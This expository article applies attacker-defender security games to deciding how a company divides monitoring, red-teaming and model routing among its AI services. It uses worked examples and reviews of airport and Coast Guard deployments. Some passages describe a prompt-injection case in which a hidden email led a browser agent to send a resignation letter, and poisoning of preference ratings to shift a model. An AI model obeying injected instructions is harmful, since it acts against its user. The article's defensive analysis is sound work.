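# Game-theoretic models of which AI systems an adversary is most likely to target

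## How a security game predicts the target

Attacker-defender games are mathematical models in which one side chooses which targets to attack, the other chooses which to protect, and neither has the resources to deal with every target. Much of the work on them followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments had to divide money and guards among cities, airports and ports. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence. A company may run a chatbot for its customers, a coding assistant for its engineers and an agent that can issue refunds, and its security team cannot watch all of them equally closely. A criminal group trying to break into one of them also has limited time.

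A game-theoretic model predicts the target by solving for the attacker's and defender's choices together. Ranking the systems by value is not enough, because the defender can make the same ranking. If the defender guards the most valuable system heavily, the second most valuable may become the better choice for the attacker. How heavily to guard the first therefore depends on how attractive the second has become.

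Hardly any of this theory is about AI. Its definitions and theorems come from work on flights, airports and terrorism, and they apply to AI systems only to the extent that someone can estimate the payoffs. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using the theory to audit training data for tampering, to divide reviewers among the areas in which a model needs testing, and to decide which model should handle which task. They list estimating the payoffs as an open problem.

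### Players, coverage and payoffs

The standard model is the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a protection plan and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. Either player can be an organisation. A target is an AI system, or a part it depends on, that the attacker can attack. In the basic game, the attacker picks exactly one target.

Coverage is the probability that a target is protected at the moment of the attack. If a monitoring team watches the chatbot on three randomly chosen nights out of ten, the chatbot's coverage is 0.3. A defender with one such team has one unit of coverage to divide among its targets, so their coverages can add up to at most 1.

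Each target has four payoffs: one for each player if the attack meets protection, and one for each if it does not. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, give this example of a single target:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

At coverage *c*, the attacker's average payoff from attacking this target is 30(1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 30 − 40*c*. This average is the target's attractiveness, the net return an attacker expects after accounting for the chance of failure and the cost of attacking. It is 30 with no coverage and 10 at a coverage of one half. If the attack has a cost whether or not it succeeds, that cost reduces both of the attacker's payoffs by the same amount.

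The prediction depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The second is that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target was protected, not on the state of the other targets. That assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it fits poorly when two AI systems run on the same component and fail together.

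The attacker and defender in a security game can value the same target differently. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, gives the Statue of Liberty as a possible example, because terrorists may value an attack on a famous landmark far more than the deaths and damage would suggest. The attacker's payoffs in the game have to reflect what the attacker wants, and the defender's own loss estimates are at best a first guess at them.

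### Why the defender moves first

Having the defender move first assumes that the attacker can observe the defender's plan before choosing a target. This is plausible because guards and monitoring rules stay in place long enough to be studied. An attacker can find and exploit the gaps in a fixed plan, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who announces "rock" is certain to lose. If the defender randomizes, the attacker can still learn the odds, but not which defenses will be in place on a given night. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that being able to commit to a random plan never lowers the first mover's equilibrium payoff.

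It can raise it a good deal. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe a small game in which one of the leader's two options is better whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play the leader therefore takes that option, the follower replies accordingly, and the leader earns 1. If the leader can instead commit to choosing between its two options by the toss of a coin, the follower has no reason to stick to that reply, and the leader earns 2.5. (This uses a convention about ties, which matters a lot for predicting targets.)

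In simultaneous play, neither side sees the other's choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. This is the natural model when the attacker cannot watch the defences. In the Stackelberg game the attacker needs to know only the protection plan, but in the simultaneous game it has to work the plan out from the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

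The defender often does not need to know whether the attacker will observe its plan before choosing a target. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, for a large class of security games, any plan that is optimal when the defender commits first is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move simultaneously. This holds if a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group. A team that watches one service at a time automatically meets this condition, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete round trips. The result also fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once. For software, this exception is more worrying than the first, because one attacker can run many attempts in parallel.

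For AI, Kim and colleagues concede that an adversary will rarely see an entire auditing policy. They defend assuming full visibility as conservative, because a plan that holds up against a well-informed attacker should also hold up against a worse-informed one. Bier makes a similar case for assuming that attackers can see defences such as costly capital improvements, which are hard to hide anyway. In her model, the defender prefers its allocation to be public.

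### Three AI services and one unit of coverage

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company runs three AI services. Successful attacks on them are worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker, and an attack on a protected service is worth nothing. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender has one unit of coverage. A service worth *v* with coverage *c* then has an attractiveness of *v*(1 − *c*).

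Kiekintveld and colleagues published an algorithm called ORIGAMI that finds the best split by pushing down the attacker's best option a step at a time. On the three services it runs like this:

1. With no coverage anywhere, the attacker's best option is the first service, at 10. A coverage of 0.4 brings it down to 6, level with the second service. That leaves 0.6 to spend.
2. From here the defender has to cover both, since otherwise the attacker just takes the one left alone. Bringing both down to 3, level with the third service, would need coverages of 0.7 and 0.5. That is 1.2 in total, and the defender has only 1.
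3. So the remaining 0.6 goes to the first two services, in the proportion that keeps their returns equal. The first gets another 0.225 and the second gets 0.375.

The final coverages are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The attacker can expect 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 from the first service, 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 from the second and 3 from the third. Setting the first two returns equal gives the same coverages. If the first service gets *c* and the second gets the rest, then 10(1 − *c*) = 6*c*, so *c* = 10/16.

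No other split does better, because keeping the attacker's expected payoff below 3.75 would require coverage above 0.625 for the first service and above 0.375 for the second, and those two figures already add up to 1.

The first two services form the attack set: the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected return once the defender has allocated protection. The third lies outside it. Nobody guards it, and the attacker still prefers the other two. Coverage spent there would change nothing for either player, and it would have to come from somewhere it was doing some good. Some more familiar ways of dividing the unit look like this:

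| How the defender divides one unit | Coverage of the services worth 10, 6 and 3 | Attacker's return from each | Best return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 6.67, 4, 2 | 6.67 |
| All on the most valuable | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 3 | 6 |
| In proportion to value | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 | 4.74, 4.11, 2.53 | 4.74 |
| Equal returns in the attack set | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 3 | 3.75 |

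Dividing coverage in proportion to value, as a sensible manager might, leaves the attacker with a payoff 26% higher than the best split does. It spends nearly a sixth of the budget on a service that the attacker would have ignored.

With a budget of more than 1.2 units, the defender also protects the third service, which enters the attack set because 1.2 units is enough to bring the returns of the first two down to 3. With 1.5 units, all three services return 2.5, and their coverages are 0.75, 0.583 and 0.167. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and colleagues, 2026) gives the general test for a unit budget: the defender can make every target equally attractive only if the resulting common return is no higher than the value of the least valuable target when unprotected. With one unit, the common return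 would be 3.33, but the third service is worth only 3, so it would need negative coverage.

Attack costs also change the best split, because a system that is expensive to attack is already partly protected. If attacking the first service cost the attacker 1 whether or not the attack succeeded, the best coverages would be 0.5625 and 0.4375, and the attacker's expected payoff would be 3.375 from either service.

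A game with three services can be solved by hand, but real problems quickly become too large for that. An earlier method listed every possible assignment of guards to targets, about 17 trillion for 10 guards and 100 targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues proposed a method that keeps only one coverage probability per target. This is enough because the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered.

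### Which of the tied targets the attacker hits

So far in the example, the attacker does equally well by attacking the service worth 10 or the service worth 6, so its payoffs alone don't determine which one it will choose.

When the attacker and defender move simultaneously, the attacker must break the tie by choosing at random, with odds that give the defender no reason to move its coverage. Moving a little coverage onto a service reduces the defender's expected loss in proportion to the service's value times the probability that it is attacked. So 10 times the probability of an attack on the first service must equal 6 times the probability of an attack on the second. Surprisingly, this means the attacker hits the less valuable service more often, choosing the service worth 6 with probability 0.625 and the service worth 10 with probability 0.375. If it attacked the service worth 10 half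 the time instead, the defender could always cover that service and cut its expected loss from 3.75 to 3.

So the most valuable target may not be the one attacked most often, even when attacker and defender agree completely about value. With 1.5 units of coverage the effect is stronger, and the service worth 3 draws 56% of the attacks. In the one-unit game, successful attacks on the second service make up 39% of all attacks, compared with 14% for the first, because the second has less coverage and attracts more attempts. A company that used its incident log to rank what attackers want would get the order wrong.

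In Korzhyk and colleagues' results, when the two players value the targets differently, the attacker's payoffs determine the defender's coverage, and the defender's payoffs determine how often the attacker hits each target in the attack set. Suppose the attacker's values are still 10 and 6, but a successful attack costs the defender 4 on the first service and 12 on the second, and the defender loses nothing if the attacked service is protected. The best coverages are still 0.625 and 0.375, but the attack frequencies change to 0.75 and 0.25, and the defender's expected loss is 3.

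The Stackelberg version does not need the attacker to randomise. It breaks ties by assuming that, among targets equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the original zero-sum example, this rule does not determine the target, because the defender expects to lose 3.75 whichever service is attacked. If the defender's losses are instead 4 and 12, then at the same coverages the defender expects to lose 1.5 from an attack on the first service and 7.5 from an attack on the second, so the model predicts an attack on the first.

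The usual justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can induce that choice with a small change in coverage. If the defender moves 0.001 of coverage from the first service to the second, the attacker expects 3.76 from the first and 3.744 from the second, so it strictly prefers the first, and the defender loses 1.504. If ties went against the defender, it would have no best plan, because it could get as close as it liked to a loss of 1.5 by making the change smaller, but at the exact tie the loss would jump to 7.5. Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that ties favour the defender partly because an equilibrium of that kind always exists.

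The mathematics is sound, but the prediction is fragile when applied to a real attacker. If the second service is worth 6.1 to the attacker rather than 6, the attack goes there even after the defender moves 0.001 of coverage, and the defender loses about five times what it expected. Moving 0.05 of coverage instead raises the defender's expected loss to 1.7, but the prediction then holds unless the second service is worth more than about 7.4 to the attacker. That seems a good trade when nobody knows the attacker's values to within a few per cent.

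The attack set is less sensitive to changes in the assumed payoffs than the choice of target within it. In the example, the third service would become worth attacking only if its value to the attacker exceeded 3.75, a quarter more than assumed. The set is therefore the more useful forecast, even before allowing for attackers whose payoffs are uncertain or who do not always pick the best option.

### Earlier models of defending many sites

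The terrorism research that preceded these algorithms considers how protecting one place changes the danger in another. According to Bier, earlier models had generally advised defenders to concentrate on the one or few assets that were most vulnerable, most valuable or most attractive. Her report summarises a model she built with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. The defender spends money to lower the probability that an attack on each site succeeds, and the attacker chooses the site where value times probability of success is highest. The attacker's values need not match the defender's, and the defender is unsure what they are.

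The attacker's rule is the same as in the three-service example, except that "probability of success" takes the place of "one minus coverage". The defender, however, has no need to randomise, because spending on a site makes it harder to attack at all times. This model fits many AI systems more naturally, since a login requirement, for example, is either in place or not. Random coverage is better suited to audits and human monitoring.

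Bier concludes that a defender with a tight budget can be right to leave a site undefended if its value is low enough, even when an attack on it is certain to succeed. She applied this to the United States government's grants for terrorism preparedness, which guaranteed every state a minimum share and so gave Wyoming more per person than New York.

Her other conclusion is that a site can be too secure. Suppose the service with a defender loss of 4 has a coverage of 0.9 that the defender cannot transfer, and the other services, including the one with a loss of 12, have none. The attacker targets the service with a loss of 12, and the defender loses 12. If the defender cut the first service's coverage to 0.35, the attacker would prefer that service, and the expected loss would drop to 2.6. A security team should not discard protection if it has any way to move it to where the loss is greater.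 But the example shows that hardening a system whose loss would be small can do harm by sending the attacker to one whose loss would be larger.

Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, studied the same problem in two companion papers from 2007. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* starts with sites whose defences have no effect on one another, then adds defences such as intelligence and border control that protect every site at once. It also covers threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and defenders who are unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* examines a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak. This defender faces a dilemma because spending more to protect a weak site can also reveal that it is weak.

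Powell (2009) state the logic most generally two years later in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, which considers a defender who allocates resources before the attacker strikes. (Blotto games are an older family of models in which two sides simultaneously divide their forces among several fronts.) He proved that the defender keeps the attacker's best return as low as possible, even though the game is not zero-sum. Among the sites that offer the highest return, the attacker then strikes the one that harms the defender least. These results match the equal returns and tie-break in the three-service example, though Powell derived them separately.

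All of these models take the targets' values as given, and how those values are measured can decide the answer. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Defense of Targets Based on Differing Measures of Attractiveness* (Bier, Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2008) examines this problem for physical targets. Suppose the first of the three services is worth 10 if value is measured by the resale price of what an attacker could steal, but only 5 if it is measured by the customers affected, while the other two stay at 6 and 3. Switching from the first measure to the second changes the best coverages in the zero-sum game from 0.625, 0.375 and 0 to roughly 0.43, 0.52 and 0.05. The second service becomes the most protected, and the third now gets some coverage.

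Security games have been used in practice. Kim and colleagues list deployments at Los Angeles International Airport, with the US Federal Air Marshals Service and with the US Coast Guard, and estimate that they saved the US government over $100 million. One of the co-authors, Milind Tambe, also worked on the 2009 algorithms. The deployments are decent evidence that the models produce schedules agencies can use, but much weaker evidence about where attackers go, because attacks on airports and flights are rare and a year without one is consistent with almost any theory of the attacker.

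The basic game models a single attack, and some of its results may no longer hold when attacks are repeated. Iqbal and colleagues study an attacker whose successful attack destroys the asset, so the attacker cannot profit from it again. Defending an asset can then make it more attractive, because it is likely to survive for another attack. The defender may therefore do best to leave part of its budget unspent.

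## A company with several AI services

A company that runs several AI services has to divide its oversight among them when it gathers training data, when it tests a model, and when it decides which model will answer which requests. Kim and colleagues propose a security game for each of these decisions. Their paper is a research agenda, with no experiments or solved examples. It describes how to set up each game and lists the obstacles to using it.

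In the training-data game, the targets are the ratings that people give to a model's answers, which developers use to teach the model what to prefer. A hostile annotator chooses which ratings to corrupt, and the developer commits to a policy for rechecking some of them. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of the ratings was enough to shift a model's outputs. They argue for random checks that concentrate on the most influential ratings, because attackers can learn to stay just below the threshold of a fixed filter. But to design those checks, the developer has to estimate how much harm each corrupted rating would do, when the data are noisy and keep changing and annotators may be working together.

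### Reviewers and task domains

Before a model is released, reviewers try to make it fail. In the game for this stage, the targets are task domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender has a limited supply of reviewers, both human experts and weaker language models. Solving the game determines how much attention each domain gets. The reviewers then test the model by their usual methods, such as writing prompts meant to get around its safeguards. Kim and colleagues expect the payoffs to differ widely between domains, because a model may make more mistakes in coding than in medicine while the medical mistakes do far more harm.

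The adversary in this game can be a real attacker looking for a domain that reviewers have neglected, or it can stand for uncertainty about where the model will fail. The best plan is different in the two cases. Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a medical assistant and a customer-service bot, and has one unit of review to divide among them. It loses 4 if reviewers miss a failure in the coding agent, 10 in the medical assistant and 3 in the customer-service bot. Against an adversary trying to do as much harm as possible, the best coverages are 0.27, 0.71 and 0.02, in the same order, and the company expects to lose 2.93 whichever service the adversary picks. If failures instead occur at random, equally often in each service, the whole unit should go to the medical assistant, for an expected loss of 2.33 per failure. Using the first plan when failures are random would therefore increase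 the expected loss by about a quarter.

Kim and colleagues list several other difficulties. They want payoffs to reflect rare disasters rather than average error rates, and they call defining such payoffs a central technical challenge. Human reviewers, language models and automated tests miss different things, so it is unclear how to combine their efforts into one coverage figure. (Ten language models that all overlook the same flaw are no better at catching it than one.) Many tasks also cross domains, as when a coding agent edits software that handles patient records, which makes it unclear what counts as one target.

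### Harm to the company and value to the attacker

A plan based only on harm assumes an attacker who wants whatever hurts the company most. Most attackers want something else, such as money or access. Suppose the three services have these values:

| Service | Worth to the attacker | Cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent | 8 | 4 |
| Medical assistant | 2 | 10 |
| Customer-service bot | 5 | 3 |

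If the attacked service is protected, the attacker again gains nothing and the company loses nothing. With one unit of coverage, the company does best to equalize the attacker's two highest expected returns, which takes coverages of 0.615 for the coding agent, 0 for the medical assistant and 0.385 for the bot. The attacker expects 3.08 from the coding agent or the bot and 2 from the medical assistant, so it does not attack the medical assistant even though that service is unprotected. The company loses 1.54 on average from an attack on the coding agent and 1.85 from an attack on the bot. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the game predicts an attack on the coding agent.

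Suppose the company has misjudged the attacker, who is an extortionist and values the medical assistant at 5 because it can reach patient records. The attacker targets the medical assistant, which is unprotected, and the company loses 10, more than six times what it expected. The attacker would have made the same choice at any value above 3.08.

If the company had known the true value, it would have chosen coverages of about 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and its expected loss would have been 1.9. So nearly all of the extra damage comes from the mistaken estimate, and very little from the attacker's greater interest in medical records.

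Ranking the services by harm does not solve the problem either. A manager who put the whole unit on the medical assistant because it could do the most damage would leave the coding agent unprotected, and the company would lose 4. The attacker chooses a target according to its own values, and the company's losses determine only how much harm a wrong guess about those values would do. The ranking by harm is therefore useful for deciding which guesses about the attacker to check most carefully. The company should find out whether the medical assistant is worth more than 3.08 to anyone capable of attacking it. The plan can stay as it is unless the assistant is worth more than that, in which case the company needs a closer estimate, because the best coverages then depend on the exact value.

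### Probabilities in place of known payoffs

Game-theoretic models often assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. They trace the assumption to a 2004 model of a classifier and an adversary, and know of no later version of that model that has dropped it.

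They favour adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event and puts probabilities on the attacker's payoffs. For the three services, a simple version goes like this:

1. The company writes down the payoffs that the attacker might have and gives each set a probability. It might think there is a 90% chance that the medical assistant is worth 2 to the attacker and a 10% chance that it is worth 5.
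2. For a given protection plan, it works out which service the attacker would choose under each set of payoffs.
3. It adds up the probabilities to get a forecast. Under the plan that leaves the medical assistant unprotected, there is a 90% chance of an attack on the coding agent and a 10% chance of an attack on the medical assistant.
4. It repeats this for other plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss.

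The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Coverage of coding agent, medical assistant and bot | Loss if the medical assistant is worth 2 | Loss if it is worth 5 | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game solution, assuming a value of 2 | 0.615, 0, 0.385 | 1.54 | 10 | 2.38 |
| Hedged | 0.50, 0.27, 0.23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Based on harm alone | 0.27, 0.71, 0.02 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Under the hedged plan, the attacker prefers the coding agent whichever value is right. The plan raises the company's expected loss by 0.46 if its original guess was correct and lowers it by 8 if the guess was wrong, so it is worth adopting once the chance of the higher value exceeds about 5.5%. The plan based on harm alone does worse in both cases, but it keeps the expected loss to at most 2.93, whatever the attacker wants. The hedged plan doesn't guarantee this limit, because if the medical assistant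 were worth 6 to the attacker, the attacker would choose it and the company would expect to lose 7.3.

Adversarial risk analysis is closer to a security game than its supporters' criticism of such games suggests. A Stackelberg game can also assign probabilities to several attacker types, each with its own aims, skills and costs. An attacker who sees the company's plan can respond to it without knowing the company's payoffs. If the company uses the same probabilities in both methods, it will arrive at the same plan.

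The methods can give different answers when the attacker has not seen the plan, because the company then also has to guess what the attacker believes about coverage. If the company were certain that the attacker would attack the highest-value service, it could put the whole unit on the coding agent and expect to lose nothing. But if the attacker had seen the plan, it would choose the bot instead and the company would lose 3. The attacker's beliefs may also depend on what it thinks the company believes, and Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that modelling this explicitly can lead to an endless hierarchy of decision problems. Assuming that the attacker sees everything avoids this hierarchy but is somewhat pessimistic.

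A more practical weakness is that the same people who guessed that the medical assistant was worth 2 also choose the probabilities. If extortion never occurred to them, they would give the higher value a probability of zero and end up with the original plan. Still, the method requires them to consider other values, and it produces a probability for each target, which is more useful than a forecast that names only one.

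### Which model handles which task

Kim and colleagues' deployment proposal is for companies that run several language models with different costs and abilities, and they mention Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI. The targets are tasks, and a company protects a task by giving it to a more reliable model.

Suppose the company has a strong model that stops 90% of attacks and a cheap one that stops 40%. Its three services get equal traffic, and it can afford the strong model for a third of all requests. With the original attacker values, the company's best plan is to randomly send 66% of coding requests and 34% of customer-service requests to the strong model. The attacker then expects about 2.15 from attacking either of those services and 1.2 from attacking the medical assistant, whose requests all go to the cheap model.

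This result is awkward because people with medical questions would get the worse model even when nobody was attacking. The game needs to give some weight to ordinary users. Random assignment also helps less if the attacker can try again. A single attack on the coding agent succeeds 27% of the time, but an attacker who makes three attempts, each assigned afresh, succeeds at least once 61% of the time.

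In practice the company would not know the 90% and 40% either. Kim and colleagues point out that the risks of each model on each task are often unknown, so a company would have to learn them while the system was running. The range of tasks is also open-ended, and some failures show up late or only when models interact.

Researchers had already worked out games of this kind for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) proposes defending against this by choosing one of several neural networks at random for each image. The attacker knows the networks and the probability of each being chosen, and decides which network to design the alteration for. The game also includes ordinary users who want accurate labels, and the best probabilities depend on how much of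 the traffic is hostile.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits with three networks. When all the traffic was hostile, the best single network mislabelled 88% of the images under the attack that worked best against it. Switching among the three with equal odds reduced this to 76%, and using the odds from the game reduced it to about 70%. At those odds the three available attacks work almost equally well, just as the attacker's returns are equal across the attack set in a security game. In a second test, on ImageNet photographs, switching among six networks correctly labelled 42% of altered images, compared with about 20% for most of the networks used alone.

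Despite these improvements, both systems still fail on most altered images, mainly because an alteration designed for one network often fools the others too. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with a score from 0 to 1, which is high when every attack that works well on one network works badly on another. Their two sets of networks scored only 0.29 and 0.34. The results may also overstate how well the systems resist attack, because each attack in the game targets a single network, and an alteration designed to fool all of them at once might work better. A company thinking of switching among language models should first check whether prompts that break one of them also break the rest.

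Switching with equal odds can even be worse than not switching. When Sengupta and colleagues used networks trained to resist one kind of attack, the most robust network alone mislabelled 20% of images in the worst case, while equal switching mislabelled about 23%. The evidence is weak because they ran the decisive attack on only 20 images, and the gap is less than one image. But the reasoning is sound, because equal odds send some of the traffic to the weakest network.

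Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, apply the same idea to training. Their learner picks one feature of the data from each group of interchangeable features, and the attacker picks one from each group to corrupt. With two groups of two, a learner that always made the same known choice would use two corrupted features. If it picks at random, it uses one on average, and the attacker cannot raise that number. Their experiment, which involved no attack, tests whether features are interchangeable. On 1,000 images of fashion products, a classifier that used 250–300 randomly chosen pixels from each image was right 77% of the time, close to the 78.6% in the control experiment.

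*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey of defences that keep changing the system under attack, lists MTDeep alongside a design that generates new models after a vision system is deployed. A year later, Rios Insua and colleagues classed randomising a model's response as security by obscurity. That label doesn't seem to fit MTDeep, whose attacker already knows the networks and the odds of each being used. Kim and colleagues have since studied the question for language models, where the payoffs are much harder to estimate. Sengupta and colleagues could run every attack against every network and count the wrong labels, but a task such as writing a program has no equally simple measure.

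### What the airport and Coast Guard deployments measured

Kim and colleagues cite a field record for security games that comes from three programs and includes estimated savings of more than $100 million. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, which has scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. IRIS assigns air marshals to flights. PROTECT randomises harbour patrols for the U.S. Coast Guard, which found that human schedulers fall into patterns that an adversary can observe and avoid.

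Kim and colleagues cite two benefit-cost studies for the savings. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, valued the airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights, while *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) covered ten research products for the Coast Guard. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give separate figures for each program:

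| Program | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARMOR (airport police) | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |

The total is well over $100 million, but 89% of it comes from the air marshals, and the other two programs together account for about $64 million. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving and PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability, and none of the figures is a count of attacks prevented. Farrow and von Winterfeldt describe their data as sparse and report large uncertainties about how much the programs reduced risk. Their method can put a value on a relative improvement in security without a measure of how secure the airport or flight was to begin with, but only if one assumes rationality.

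The evaluators were also not independent. CREATE, the research centre at the University of Southern California that did the 2022 study, lists all three programs among its products. It reports that its analyses did well in peer review and that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects it selected.

The air marshal figure raises a further question, because the service did not use the game for its largest decision, which was how to divide its resources between domestic and international flights. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the service considered its travel budget and staff numbers, but not risk, when it first made this split each year. IRIS may have improved the choice of international flights, but it could not correct a poor split.

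*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the available evidence on ARMOR at the Los Angeles airport. Two of the four researchers had helped to develop ARMOR. By the game model's own measure, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one. In laboratory games where people tried to steal pirates' treasure, ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition. At the real checkpoints, police found firearms in seven stops during January 2009.

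Taylor and colleagues call the seven stops encouraging but not conclusive. They had no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and a larger budget had allowed the airport to run several checkpoints a day instead of one. They also could not measure deterrence, because nobody can count attacks that never took place.

They also tested how much the schedules depended on the estimated payoffs. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the schedule for two changed slightly. This is only weak evidence that the schedules can tolerate errors in the estimates, because the attacker's payoffs determine the coverage in the basic security game, so changing only the defender's losses should make little difference. A harder test would change the attacker's payoffs, since misestimating those is what left the medical assistant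 unprotected.

Success also means something different for a company. Taylor and colleagues reason that ARMOR has successfully defended the airport if it causes an attacker to go elsewhere. Security researchers use the term "displacement" when an attack moves from a hardened target to another one. If the other target is the company's own medical assistant, displacement may be the worst possible outcome.

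In other ways, AI services are better than airports for testing security games. Taylor and colleagues compare airport security with fraud and intrusion detection, where attacks are frequent, companies have data on many of them, people can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and defenders can try several strategies on live traffic. Much of this should hold for attacks on chatbots and coding agents. A company could choose weeks at random in which to divide its monitoring according to a security game, divide it in proportion to each service's value in the other weeks, and compare the losses. It could also see whether attackers moved to the services that the game left uncovered, though it would have to limit the harm they could do there during the trial.

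## When testing and repair make an AI system not worth attacking

In the games so far, the attacker always attacks something, and the defender can only influence the choice of target. A company can also try to make an attack unprofitable. For AI systems, much of that work is finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone else exploits them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the testing and repair of a web browser with an AI agent that clicks and types for its user. Attackers can target the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read. OpenAI trained a language model to search for such attacks. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained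 the agent to resist these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to keep making it harder to exploit.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models how high the cost must be to make an attack not worthwhile. The model is specific to AI systems but covers only one at a time.

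### The race to find a flaw

The system has a flaw that neither side has found. The defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker observes it and decides how hard to search. The model has six quantities (*c* now stands for a cost, not for coverage):

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *a* | The attacker's search effort |
| *r* | Search productivity, the rate at which one unit of effort finds the flaw |
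| *c* | The attacker's cost per unit of effort |
| *v* | The value to the attacker of each unit of time that the exploit works |
| *m* | The rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before an attack |
| μ | The rate at which the defender repairs the system after a successful attack |

All the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of success in the next hour is the same however long the search has already lasted. If *m* is 0.25 per week, the defender takes four weeks on average. The attacker's best choice then follows in four steps:

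1. The attacker finds the flaw first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*).
2. If it does, the exploit works for an average time of 1/μ and earns *v*/μ.
3. The attacker pays *ca* in advance whether or not it wins, so its expected return is (*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.
4. Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The attacker stops where the gain from a little more effort equals its cost, at *a* = (1/*r*)(√(*vrm*/(*c*μ)) − *m*). If this is negative, the best effort is zero.

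The attacker's best effort is zero exactly when *m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*. This deterrence threshold is the level of protection at which attacking is no longer worthwhile. The first bit of effort adds *r*/*m* per unit to the probability of winning the race, and a win is worth *v*/μ, so the expected return is *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit. If that doesn't exceed *c*, the return on later effort won't either.

Below the threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − √(*m*μ*c*/(*vr*)). For example, a customer-support bot might have *v* = 100, *r* = 1, *c* = 25, μ = 1 and *m* = 0.25 (illustrative figures, with time in weeks). Here *m*μ is 0.25, well below the threshold of 4, so the attacker puts in 0.75 units of effort and succeeds 75% of the time.

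If the company raises *m* to 1, the attacker searches harder, increasing its effort to one full unit to remain competitive, but succeeds only 50% of the time. It gives up only when *m* reaches 4. A company that improved its testing and then saw more attempted attacks could easily draw the wrong conclusion that the testing was not working.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, had found the same rise and fall in a model of computer systems in general. The attacker can try repeatedly, with the same chance of success each time. If an attempt costs 1 and a breach is worth 10, the attacker makes no attempts when that chance is 9.5% or less, and makes the most, about 3.7, when it is about 24%.

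### How much protection to buy

Deterrence can cost the defender more than the attacks would. Majumdar and Chavan first hold the repair rate μ fixed and work out how much discovery is worth buying. Let *L* be the defender's loss per unit of time that the system stays compromised, *m*₀ the discovery rate it already has, and κ the cost of raising that rate by one unit, using automated tests or human testers, whichever is cheaper. The rate needed for deterrence is *M* = *vr*/(*c*μ). If *m*₀ is below *M*, there are three possibilities:

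- If κ ≥ *L*/(2μ√(*Mm*₀)), the defender adds no protection and accepts the risk.
- If κ ≤ *Lc*/(2*vr*), it raises the discovery rate to *M*, and the attacker stays away.
- If κ is between those values, it raises the rate to *L*²/(4κ²μ²*M*), and the attacker continues with a lower chance of success.

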